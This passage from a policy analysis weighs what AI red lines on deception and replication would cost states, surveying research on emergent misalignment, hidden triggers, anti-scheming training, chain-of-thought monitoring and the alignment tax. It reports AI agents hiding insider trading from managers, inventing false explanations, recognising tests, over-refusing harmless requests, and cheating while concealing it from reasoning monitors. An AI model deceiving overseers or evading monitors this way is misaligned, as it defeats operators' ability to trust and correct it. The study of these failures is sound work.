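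Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work suggesting that general bad behaviour is a more stable result of training than bad behaviour confined to one task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open and cautions that measured rates of misalignment change when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. Some of the recorded misalignment may be a general loss of ability.

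### Does permission contain the spread?

It matters whether deception is authorized, because a system that lies on orders is doing what its operators want. Betley and colleagues tested a similar case by keeping the same flawed code but changing the requests so that people wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on that version did not become broadly misaligned. One explanation is that the original examples implied a malicious assistant, while the revised ones were consistent with a helpful one.

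Other researchers turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for or explains the bad behaviour, then remove it when the model goes into use. In ordinary tests, this prevents most of the spread of bad behaviour to other situations.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the misalignment can come back. They repeated the experiment with classroom requests, then worded the test questions to resemble the training requests. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, compared with almost never in the standard test. Models trained on flawed code with an instruction to be malicious also misbehaved later under harmless prompts, including an instruction to be truth-seeking.

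Their experiment with deliberate lies most closely resembles an order to deceive. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and everything else truthfully and helpfully. They trained it on such answers, then asked it open-ended questions on other subjects with the instruction still in place. It gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time when trained on its own lies and 21.6 percent when trained on another model's. The model trained on its own lies did not show this problem under similar instructions that asked for correct answers or merely obvious ones.

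An AI system sent to deceive an enemy would normally still have those orders in its context when it reported to its operators. The trivia model misbehaved when its instruction was in context, even though that instruction required honesty about other matters. The misbehaviour was a mixture of bad answers, not specifically lies to an operator, so the percentages don't measure how often a military system would mislead its commander.

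Marking bad behaviour with a special label has the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) attached an invented word to the bad examples so that the model would confine the behaviour to that context. On questions like those in training, the misalignment score was 0.21 without any cue. It rose to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine, 0.43 for a simulation and 0.38 for a sandbox. If a system had learned to deceive in exercises labelled as simulations, an officer who used that word in a genuine request might be deceived too.

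Testers may be able to find some of these triggers in advance. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when the model's internal activity is similar to its activity under the training instruction. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did.

A state could also use one model to deceive the enemy and another to report to the commander. The reporting model would have no training in deception and no orders to deceive, and it would read the complete record of what the first model wrote. That record would have to be one the first model couldn't alter. The state would pay for the second model and for the computing power to read everything, a modest expense for a negotiation and a larger one for thousands of false identities.

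### What honesty training achieves

The red line requires developers to reduce deception of operators, and several methods do so. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on training two OpenAI models to consult written rules against covert action before acting. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or distorting relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of tests for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

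Part of the fall may have come from the models suspecting a test. The trained models reasoned more often that someone might be evaluating them, and the researchers found that models behaved better when they thought so. The rate in actual use could therefore be higher than 0.4 percent. Overseers can sometimes spot such suspicions in a model's reasoning, but only when the model writes them down.

In December 2025, OpenAI described a different approach, called confessions. After answering, the model writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. Developers reward this account only for honesty, and an admission does not reduce the reward for the original answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 broke its instructions without admitting it in about 4.4 percent of cases. Confessions do not prevent bad behaviour, and a model can fail to admit a mistake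 it has not noticed. But they suit deception that operators have ordered unusually well, because a system could in principle mislead an enemy and then give its operators a full account.

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents in a simulated investment firm would be honest with their manager after receiving illegal inside information about a merger. In 62 percent of runs without extra training, teams of agents traded on the information, hid the reason and kept up the deception when their manager asked directly. General training in honesty, with no examples from finance, reduced that to 30 percent. Using a smaller, honest model to correct a larger model's answers cut sustained deception from 80 to 3 percent in the setting where the firm's survival was at stake and the agents had instructions to act ethically.

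Instructions alone can reduce deception. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) told models doing software work to be honest and allowed them to refuse improper requests. Active deception fell from 63 to 18 percent, and passive deception from 79 to 40 percent. The models also refused some requests they had previously attempted. A software company may still be better off, since some of those requests were impossible or involved misleading someone, but an intelligence agency may need a model specifically to mislead people.

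Casey and colleagues measured this loss in their game. Honesty training reduced one open model's deception from 86 to 6 percent of games. The model also got a food room to itself, its best possible result, in only 37 percent of games, down from 80 percent. Steering, a technique that adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, eliminated deception in 49 games but reduced that share to 27 percent. The model still made legal moves and cast its votes correctly, so the researchers attributed the worse results mainly to its changed behaviour, though they couldn't rule out a loss of ability.

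The model had become honest with its competitors. The Beijing red line doesn't require honesty towards competitors, but a state would lose much the same advantage if the only reliable honesty training made its systems honest with everyone. Casey and colleagues also warn that models may have recognised the game as a test, which they expect would make the measured deception too low.

Commercial developers often want their models to be honest with everyone, not only with operators. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a model specification under which the AI should be transparent with those who oversee it and should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". An agency that bought such a model to deceive on command would have to retrain it or commission another. That expense results from the developer's policy and would exist without a treaty, so it counts as a compliance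 cost only if the treaty adopts the same broad rule.

Repairing a model after harmful training is only partly effective. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice reduced one model's honesty score from 56.3 to 46.2 percent and raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. Steering the model's activations raised the honesty score to 79.4 percent, higher than before the training, but lowered the rate of misaligned answers only to 24.2 percent. A state that trained a model to deceive and then repaired it enough to pass an honesty test could still have a model with other problems.

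### Secrets, inspectors and allies

Every government keeps secrets from people it deals with peacefully, and an AI system that handles those secrets will sometimes face questions about them. Suppose a foreign inspector asks a classified system what it does. If the system follows instructions to decline, it withholds the truth without lying. If it plans cyberattacks but says it manages fuel supplies, it lies about an ability that the Beijing text covers, to someone who may count as a regulator. If it actually reads satellite photographs, the same lie may fall outside the text, because it doesn't hide an ability to cross another red line.

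Models told to keep a secret may deceive instead of just withholding information. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, simulated an office in which AI agents assigned work for their employees. Two employees had privately refused to work with a colleague because he had harassed them. Their agents had instructions to keep confidences, and other agents pressed them to explain their choices. Of 135 open-model agents that tried to respect the refusal, 107 gave false or misleading explanations, although nobody had told them to deceive.

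Agents revealed the secret in 71 percent of cases with no instruction about confidentiality, 29 percent with a moderate instruction and 1 percent with a strict one. But most runs ended without a valid assignment because neither agent would give way. A classified system under strict secrecy might face the same choice between inventing an explanation and obstructing an inspection.

Training can help an agent guard information without refusing all cooperation. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), models trained to protect their own side when dealing with an opponent leaked less and served their side better. *Loyal Agents* judged each reply separately, so it's unclear whether the models would keep information from an inspector who spent a week rephrasing the same question.

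Refusals can also reveal information. If a system answers questions about nine bases but declines to discuss the tenth, the inspector learns which base matters. Governments could avoid this by agreeing beforehand on subjects a system will never discuss and requiring truthful answers on everything else. A state would then give up the option of having its AI lie about replication or other covered matters, a loss that would mainly hurt states planning to cheat.

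Allies that share a system face a different problem. Suppose two countries share an AI that tracks ships, and one orders it to hide that country's submarines from the other's officers. The officers are operators, so the order would violate a rule against misleading operators. The country could get the same result by withholding its submarine data from the system. The AI would then report honestly on the data it had, and any deception would come from officials, whom a red line on AI behaviour doesn't cover.

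### Why a ban on the ability would cost more

A ban on the ability to deceive would remove most of these options and many unrelated ones. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes an agent that plays games with hidden roles. It estimates how each possible action would change the other team's beliefs about its role, then picks one that advances its aim while keeping its role hidden. A diplomat's assistant could use the same kind of estimate to avoid an accidental threat, and an intelligence analyst could use it to work out why an enemy had left a convoy in plain sight. A state that removed this skill would be worse at recognising deception as well as practising it.

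Such a ban would also leave very few models legal. All eight models in Casey and colleagues' game deceived their competitors at least sometimes. Inspectors could test for the ability by ordering a model to lie, and in the customer-service study, a direct order substantially increased deception in most of the 18 models. Developers would have to remove an ability that models learn from ordinary human writing, and nobody has shown how to do that while keeping the ability to predict what people believe.

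A state can ban AI that is disposed to deceive its overseers without banning the ability to deceive, which it could still use against enemies. It would have to train its AI to be honest with overseers, test for hidden triggers, and use separate systems for deceiving and reporting. If the honesty training also made the AI more honest with enemies, the state would lose some of its ability to deceive them. As with replication, inspectors would find a ban on the disposition harder to check than a ban on the ability.

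Developers also need deceptive models to enforce the narrower ban. Researchers often test lie detectors on models they have trained to be dishonest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) proposes games in which good liars tend to win. When two equally skilled players compete and only one has a lie detector, that player should win more than half the time if the detector works. Researchers couldn't run this test with models that were unable to lie.

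## How much capability do honesty and oversight take away?

Researchers usually measure the performance part of the alignment tax by giving a model the same tasks before and after safety training and subtracting the second score from the first. If a model solves 80 percent of the problems before training and 77 percent afterwards, the tax is 3 percentage points. If it solves 82 percent afterwards, the tax is −2 points, because the training helped.

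The same loss in percentage points can matter more for a strong model. A fall from 80 to 77 percent raises the number of failures by 15 percent, but a fall from 98 to 95 percent multiplies it by two and a half. A navy that used a model to tell warships from ferries would care more about the number of failures than the percentage points lost.

### The choice of comparison model

The measured loss of capability depends on which model is used as the baseline. OpenAI compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, a raw language model, so its results combined the effects of making a model helpful and making it safe. Many later studies start from a public "instruct" model, which its developer has already trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. These studies measure the capability lost through further safety training, but leave out any capability lost during the developer's earlier training.

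Researchers can also work backwards by disabling the safety training of a finished model. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) did this by altering the model's weights to block a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal. The method is cheap, but it may damage other skills, and a damaged comparison model makes the tax look smaller than it is. As a check, they trained two models from the same 8-billion-parameter base. Both received the same 60,000 multilingual examples, followed by 20,000 English safety examples for one and 20,000 ordinary examples for the other. A pair like this gives the cleanest measurement because the models differ only in their safety training, but a government that wanted such a pair at the frontier would have to pay for part of the training twice.

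Small differences in scores are hard to interpret even with a good comparison. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 highly saturated, meaning the best models' scores were too close together to separate reliably. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A reported capability loss of one point may therefore be due to chance.

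Safety scores can also overstate how aligned a model is. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* shows that an audit's score is only an upper limit on alignment if nobody knows what share of failures the audit catches. If an audit finds 10 failures but catches only one in three, the model has about 30. Training it to avoid the other 20 might take away more capability.

### Early measurements

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2021 that modest interventions, such as a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, did not reduce the performance of large models. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT lost performance on some standard tests, but OpenAI mostly reversed those losses.

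The results were worse for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) found that training such models to be safe made them worse at reasoning. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) notes that reasoning suffered more than other abilities. That would be a serious loss for a state, which would want advanced AI largely for planning, research and analysis.

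### Protecting other skills during training

Newer methods try to stop safety training from disturbing other skills. Training changes a model's weights in small steps, and a step that improves one skill can harm another. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this harm with gradient projection. The method uses about 200 examples of each general skill to work out which weight changes would affect those skills, then removes those changes from each safety step. If a step would move the weights 4 units in a direction that affects only safety and 3 units in a direction that also affects general skills, projection keeps only the 4-unit movement.

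They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 10,000 safety examples. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Before | After ordinary safety training | After training with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| Following instructions | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| General knowledge | 73.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
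| Short factual questions | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Coping with deliberately altered text | 77.6 | 69.5 | 69.7 |

Ordinary training lowered the model's instruction-following score by 7 points. Projection reduced this loss to 1.3 points, but it also reduced the safety gain by about 3 points. It made almost no difference on altered text, where the model still lost nearly 8 points. The method protects only skills that resemble the developer's examples, so an army that wanted to keep a model's ability to read damaged radio transcripts would have to include some among those examples.

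Losses can be much larger. When Sun and colleagues gave Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct two kinds of safety training in a row, its score for following instructions fell by 24 points, from 67.3 to 43.3. With projection, it fell by 9.6 points. Projection also raised training time by about 61 percent in one comparison, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. This extra time is a development tax in Leike's sense, but it applies only to the safety training, which is a small part of the cost of building a model.

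*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning models. Another AI model grades whether the chain of thought identifies a harmful request, whether the reasoning or answer contains anything harmful, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers safe and useful advice. These grades serve as rewards in training. When a training step for safety would work against one that improves reasoning, the method removes the conflicting part.

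A 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8 percent, while its average for mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8 percent. That second average hides a larger loss on one coding test, where the model's score fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent. The researchers also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 using 1,024 Chinese-made AI chips, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3 percent.

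The main loss was that the model refused more harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 4.7 percent of them before the training and 47.7 percent afterwards. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced this to 22.3 percent and lowered the safety score by about 3 points. A mathematics test would not measure this loss, but an intelligence analyst would notice it if the model refused to explain how an enemy's mine worked.

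### Teaching alignment earlier

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text used in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. For one model, about 1 percent of that text consisted of synthetic stories, news articles and research papers about AI systems that behaved well when the stakes were high.

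They then gave the models thousands of questions that offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, on subjects such as deception, seeking power and avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model that had read the synthetic documents. On questions about situations that the documents hadn't been written to cover, the rates were 40 and 6 percent. The difference persisted after further training in the style of commercial developers, when the rates were 34 and 9 percent with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

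The average score on seven tests of capability fell from 49 to 45 percent. Most of the loss came from a few tests, including school-level science and physical common sense, which each fell by 11 points. When the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth or the last hundredth of the initial training, the average was 47 percent. They trained each model only once, so they couldn't tell how much of the loss was due to chance.

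The models in these comparisons differ mainly in the text about AI they were trained on, which makes the effect of that text unusually easy to isolate. The questions also test behavior closer to the proposed red lines than requests for bomb-making instructions do. But a model that picks the honest option in a multiple-choice question may behave differently on a task that takes hours and involves tools.

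### Unequal costs between countries

Safety training may reduce the same model's helpfulness by different amounts for officials in different countries. Yoon and colleagues tested four large models with harmless questions that sound dangerous, since ordinary questions seldom trigger a model's safety behaviour. They asked the questions in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and used another AI model to judge whether the original model or a version with its safety training disabled gave the more helpful answer. They measured the loss of helpfulness by how often the judge chose the disabled version.

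In most of the models, this loss was larger in other languages than in English. Speakers of several of these languages also got weaker protection against harmful requests. Refusals explained much of the loss on the hardest set of questions but little of it on the other two. On those two, the original models answered most questions but gave fewer practical steps and covered less of the topic, which a test that counted only refusals would have missed.

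Alibaba's Qwen3 reversed the pattern. The judge preferred the disabled version in 57.4 percent of cases in English and an average of 47.9 percent in four other languages. The figures were similar for the pair of models trained for comparison, at 57.9 percent in English and 41.6 percent in the other languages. The researchers attribute the lower figures outside English to safety training that often failed to take effect in those languages.

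These percentages measure preferences, not the share of capability a model lost. Still, a government in Seoul or Hanoi that relied on tests in English could easily underestimate what its officials would lose.

Governments that depend on foreign models may also want to change the models' values. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting frontier models for national use, describes doing this for models of two sizes with "essentially no capability loss". In its best result, the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by 0.8 percent.

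Such changes may need repeating. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) derives conditions under which further training on harmless tasks inevitably erodes safety. The damage grows as the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long would do 16 times the damage. A defence ministry that kept updating a model on its own documents might therefore have to repeat the alignment work after each update. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect of their synthetic documents persisted through further harmless training, so the choice of method may determine how often a state has to repeat that work.

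### When a larger model pays less

Young has a theory of why some skills suffer more than others. A model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in this space. Developers can make the model safer without affecting what it can do if the safety direction is at right angles to every capability direction. If it overlaps with one of them, some of the available safety gain comes with a change in that capability.

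The tax rate, written τ, measures the overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is

B√(1 − τ)

where B is how far the developer lets training change the model. If τ is 0.19, the developer can get 90 percent of the possible gain for nothing. If τ is 0.96, only 20 percent of it is free. The formula doesn't show whether the overlap is harmful. If improving a capability also moves the model towards safety, the overlap helps, and Young calls this a negative tax.

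Some overlap is accidental. A model has to represent more ideas than it has dimensions, so unrelated ideas share space. If m unrelated capabilities point in random directions in a model with d dimensions, they add about m/d to the tax rate. For 400 such capabilities, that is 0.1 in a model with 4,000 dimensions and 0.025 in one with 16,000. The tax could therefore shrink as models grow, unless the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions.

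The rest of the overlap comes from the tasks themselves, and a larger model would not reduce it. Young's example is persuasive writing, which relies on the same skills as manipulation, such as working out what readers believe and which objections they will raise. Deceiving people and understanding them probably overlap for the same reason.

In the experiments on gradient projection, ordinary safety training lowered the instruction-following scores of Qwen models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points, respectively. The 3-billion-parameter model lost the least, but its safety also improved the least. The loss didn't shrink steadily as model size increased, though three small models are too few to establish whether larger models generally lose less capability.

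Young's theory describes small changes and average behaviour, and Young expects safety that has to withstand deliberate attacks to take away more capability. The theory also assumes that the safety direction is already known. A developer who picked the wrong direction could move the model a long way along it and lose little capability, but the model would be no more honest.

### Refusal is not honesty

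Most of these studies measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it is honest or controllable. A model can refuse to explain how to make nerve gas and still lie to its operators about a task it failed, while another might answer every question about nerve gas and be honest and easy to shut down. Frank (2026) makes the related criticism, in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, that current evaluations mostly check whether models recognise dangerous concepts and refuse harmful requests, and so miss how a model gets from recognising a concept to acting on it.

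The red lines on autonomous replication and deceptive AI don't require a military model to refuse questions about weapons. A state could comply with both and leave out much of the training that causes false refusals, so many of the capability losses measured in 2026 would not result from compliance.

The state would instead need training that makes a model report truthfully and accept correction, and far fewer studies have measured how much capability that takes away. OpenAI's anti-scheming training, which is closer to what the red line requires, greatly reduced covert actions. Honesty training made one model much less successful in the four-room game, but that model had also become honest with its competitors. The small capability losses reported for refusal training and the large loss in the game are therefore both weak evidence of how much capability honesty towards operators would take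 away.

### Removing a capability on purpose

Developers can also reduce a capability deliberately by removing a subject from the training data. Tice and colleagues note that rigorous filtering can leave a model deeply ignorant of a chosen technical topic. They trained one model without most of the text about AI, using a filter that flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining data. Its average score on the seven tests was 48 percent, compared with 49 percent for the ordinary model. Those tests mostly cover other subjects, so they show that the removal did little harm elsewhere but don't measure how much knowledge of AI the model lost.

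The loss in the chosen skill could matter more to a state. Suppose, as an invented example, that removing material about cyberattacks cut a model's score on a hacking test from 90 to 80 percent. The model would fail twice as often, but it would still pass most of the test.

A treaty that banned the ability to self-replicate would require cuts of this kind. They would hurt an agency that breaks into foreign networks, and they could also weaken defence, since people who protect a network need to know how attackers get in. Young makes the same point about chemistry, where useful work can require some of the same knowledge as making dangerous compounds.

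A ban only on copying without approval would avoid these losses.

### Why readable reasoning costs something

Overseers can also check a model by reading its chain of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to look for cheating by a more capable model that was learning to program. GPT-4o caught 95 percent of two common kinds of cheating when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions, but 60 percent when it could see only the actions and final answers.

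A developer might go further and penalise the model in training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. A monitor that reads only the reasoning can't distinguish the two behaviours, so training encourages both. Baker and colleagues found that a little of this training produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before. With too much of it, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed it.

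They therefore suggest that developers avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought. Developers who follow this advice give up the early improvement. They may also have to give up penalties for long reasoning, which would save money, and training that makes the reasoning fit to show to customers. Developers can easily replace that training by having a separate model write a summary for customers. The other two are real losses and are part of what OpenAI's researchers call the monitorability tax, the extra computation or lost performance that a developer accepts to keep a model's reasoning readable.

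A developer can also accept this tax by using a smaller model. A small model does less computation for each word it writes than a large one, so it can work out less of a problem internally and has to write down more steps to reach the same answer. This gives the monitor more to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this on a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of up to about 100, comparing them at equal levels of skill in mathematics, science and coding. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

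Suppose, using invented numbers, that a large model uses 10 units of computation per word and solves a problem in 1,000 words, for a total of 10,000 units. A small model uses 2 units per word but needs 8,000 words, for a total of 16,000. A state that chooses the small model gets the same answer but uses 60 percent more computation. If it used those 16,000 units on the large model instead, it would get a somewhat better answer that was harder to check. OpenAI found that the capability lost by choosing the small model was minor compared with the gain in readability.

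OpenAI did not count the extra time. If both models in the example generated text at the same speed, the small one would take eight times as long. The delay might not matter for an intelligence report due in the morning, but it would rule out the small model for missile defence.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues score readability by multiplying the share of cases with a given behaviour that a monitor catches by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent and clears 95 percent scores 0.855. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Across 24 test environments, longer reasoning generally led to higher scores, and monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers.

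The paper also describes a way to limit the extra computation. After a model has answered, the overseer can ask a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything improper, and read the model's new reasoning. These questions improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short, and they use extra computation only when someone decides to investigate.

Guan and colleagues found no sign that reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to reason by trial and error, was making OpenAI's models materially less readable at the scale used at the time. But they trained each model size only once, and one size didn't fit the trend.

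### Readable reasoning may not last

The same researchers describe several ways that models' reasoning might become harder to read. Developers may reward shorter reasoning, and some stages of training may accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought. Larger models may rely less on written reasoning, and new designs may not use it at all. OpenAI also warns that reinforcement learning on a much larger scale could still do harm. Losing readable reasoning would matter because monitors that saw only actions or short reasoning often missed the behavior they were meant to detect.

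If larger models did come to rely less on written reasoning, the monitorability tax would rise. A developer who wanted to keep reasoning readable might have to limit pretraining larger models on more data, which has produced much of the progress in AI. In the example of the two models, the next large one might solve the problem in 100 words and solve others that the small one couldn't solve in a million. Extra computation for the small model would no longer make up the difference, and a state would have to choose between the stronger model and the one it could check.

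Neither red line requires a state to use models with readable reasoning. But if reading the chain of thought is the best way for a government to learn that its AI is misleading it, a promise about deceptive AI will be much harder to keep without giving up whatever capability is lost by keeping the reasoning readable.

### Will the tax stay small?

People who expect the tax to stay small can point to results so far. OpenAI recovered most of InstructGPT's losses by changing the training data, gradient projection removed most of the loss in several skills, and Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from documents added near the end of pretraining. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that a significant tax looks increasingly unlikely. It cites a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers, about 65 percent of whom disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment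 research are mutually exclusive. The survey is evidence of what researchers believe, but a government can't use it to estimate how large the tax will be.

A state might also accept reduced capability only on dangerous tasks. Suppose 5 percent of an agency's work is risky enough to need a more readable model that uses three times as much computation. The agency's total computation would rise by only 10 percent, but it would double if half the work needed that model. The saving depends on sorting the tasks correctly, and a system that plans to deceive its operators could do so during work that looked routine. Risky tasks are also likely to include many that a state cares about most, such as cyber operations and research into better AI.

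The opposite view is that present measurements are almost no guide to superintelligent systems, meaning those far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to align such a system with anything like current techniques. Developers train for good behaviour but can't specify what goals the system will end up with, and a method that works on weaker systems may fail on one that could overpower its makers. People might not survive that failure to learn from it and try again. If this is right, no amount of money or lost performance would be enough to align a superintelligence with the methods available now, so the tax is unbounded.

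The disagreement depends partly on whether methods that work on systems people can check will also work on systems they can't. Every measurement of the tax compares a model with a safer version that someone has built and tested. Nobody has built a safe superintelligence to use in such a comparison, and the tax measured on weaker models could stay small until the methods stopped working. Optimists can reply that capabilities may grow gradually enough for researchers to notice problems and fix them, perhaps with the help of AI systems they already trust. That reply would be weaker if models' reasoning became harder to read, because researchers would lose one of their main ways to notice problems.

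For the systems of the next year or two, a state can reasonably expect honesty and oversight to cause small losses on most tests and larger ones in skills that nobody thought to protect. It should also expect to use more computing power if it wants reasoning that its overseers can read. For superintelligence, on the pessimistic view, a state couldn't build an aligned system however much it spent. But it would lose very little by agreeing not to build an unaligned one, because it could never have controlled that system well enough to benefit from it.

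## Are controllable systems more useful to a state?

Capability tests measure how well a model performs a task, but they seldom measure whether it would stop if told to or whether its account of its own work is true. A commander needs to know both before relying on it. If control is part of what makes an AI system useful, a state has its own reasons to build controllable systems, and it would lose little by forbidding those that escape or mislead their operators. Safety training reduces performance only slightly on most tests, and that loss would matter less to the state than the gain in reliability.

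### Orders, reports and stopping

The argument for controllable systems starts with what a commander needs from them. A system ordered to jam every radar along a border except the one beside an airport has to follow the exception as well as the order. It also has to report accurately what happened, because the commander's next order depends on that report. Finally, it has to stop when told, since a government can't offer a ceasefire if its own weapons won't stop firing.

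Honest reports can be worth more than extra skill. Suppose an operation has ten tasks that must all succeed, and an AI system completes each one 95 percent of the time. If it reports every task as done, nobody repeats the failures, and the operation succeeds 60 percent of the time. If it reports its failures and has time to retry each failed task once, the operation succeeds 98 percent of the time. With a more skilled system that completed 98 percent of its tasks but hid its failures, the operation would succeed only 82 percent of the time. An army is therefore better off with the less skilled system that reports its failures, unless there is no time for a second attempt.

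AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* makes a commercial version of this argument. Companies adopted training on human feedback, which began as an alignment technique, because it made their models better products. The essay compares aligned AI to the F-16, a light fighter that military leaders first dismissed as impractical but that later outperformed heavier aircraft. AE Studio does alignment research and wants governments to fund more of it, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Most of the essay's ten examples are about accuracy. In one, a model that learned to criticise wrong solutions matched models that had needed 140 times as much computation at mathematics. That gain is real, but it is little evidence about whether a model stops when told or admits to breaking a rule.

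An obedient system can still be incompetent. It may try to attack only the targets its orders describe and mistake a bus for a missile launcher. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) criticize AI companies for replacing engineering's strict meaning of safety with looser ideas such as alignment. Engineers traditionally start from a level of risk that society accepts. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target of 0.1. There are no agreed figures of this kind for AI.

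Khlaaf and West think that rushing AI into military service at lower standards could put the United States at a disadvantage against China, because an adversary could exploit faults in the systems. Their argument supports the view that safer systems are more useful. It also implies that a model can do well in alignment tests and still be unfit to control a weapon.

### American and Chinese doctrine

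Under American doctrine, soldiers are expected to show both obedience and initiative. The US Army uses an approach called mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it, especially if they lose contact. This works only if the commander can trust them to stay within that purpose. In January 2023, the Pentagon's revised directive on autonomy in weapons set a similar standard for machines. Weapons had to work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and stay within the time and area the commander intended. If they couldn't, they had to break off or ask for instructions. The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, also required that people be able to switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways.

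The rules on AI are strictest for nuclear weapons. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. In that review, the United States promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz notes that China, France and Britain have also said they won't integrate AI into key nuclear decisions, and that American forces have been slow to adopt AI in critical systems partly because they fear they can't fully validate it.

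China also publicly treats unpredictability as a defect. In a 2022 working paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China described unacceptable weapons by five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts and that it can learn to do more than people expected. The definition is narrow, because a weapon apparently needs all five features to count, and a diplomatic paper is weaker evidence than orders to troops. But the Communist Party insists on absolute command of the armed forces, which gives it an obvious reason to dislike weapons that change their own behaviour.

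Horowitz suggests that autocratic governments may embrace military AI because they distrust their own soldiers. A few loyal officers could run robotic units from a central post, and algorithms could reduce the number of people between a leader and a nuclear launch. He thinks China may be especially inclined to centralise because, unlike many autocracies, it doesn't divide its forces against each other. A leader who distrusts his soldiers has a strong interest in obedient machines, since AI that misled him would be no safer than the disloyal officers it replaced. But Horowitz also expects autocratic leaders to accept more dangerous uses of AI in nuclear forces, so a government can value obedience and still take serious risks.

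### Trust and overconfidence

Horowitz expects militaries to be cautious mainly because they want their systems to work, but they can misjudge which ones do. In his account, people often expect too much of a new technology at first, and operators rely on it too heavily. After disappointments or accidents, they may trust it too little. With more experience, their expectations come closer to what the technology can do.

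Armies have trusted weapons both too much and too little. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly forces because they had false confidence in the system's identification of targets. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to faster-loading ones that were already mature, which probably hurt their army's performance. More recently, soldiers told researchers they would rather get air support from a plane with a pilot than from a drone, even when the two had identical capabilities.

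A machine that is nearly always right can be especially misleading. Horowitz cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag and followed its bad advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct.

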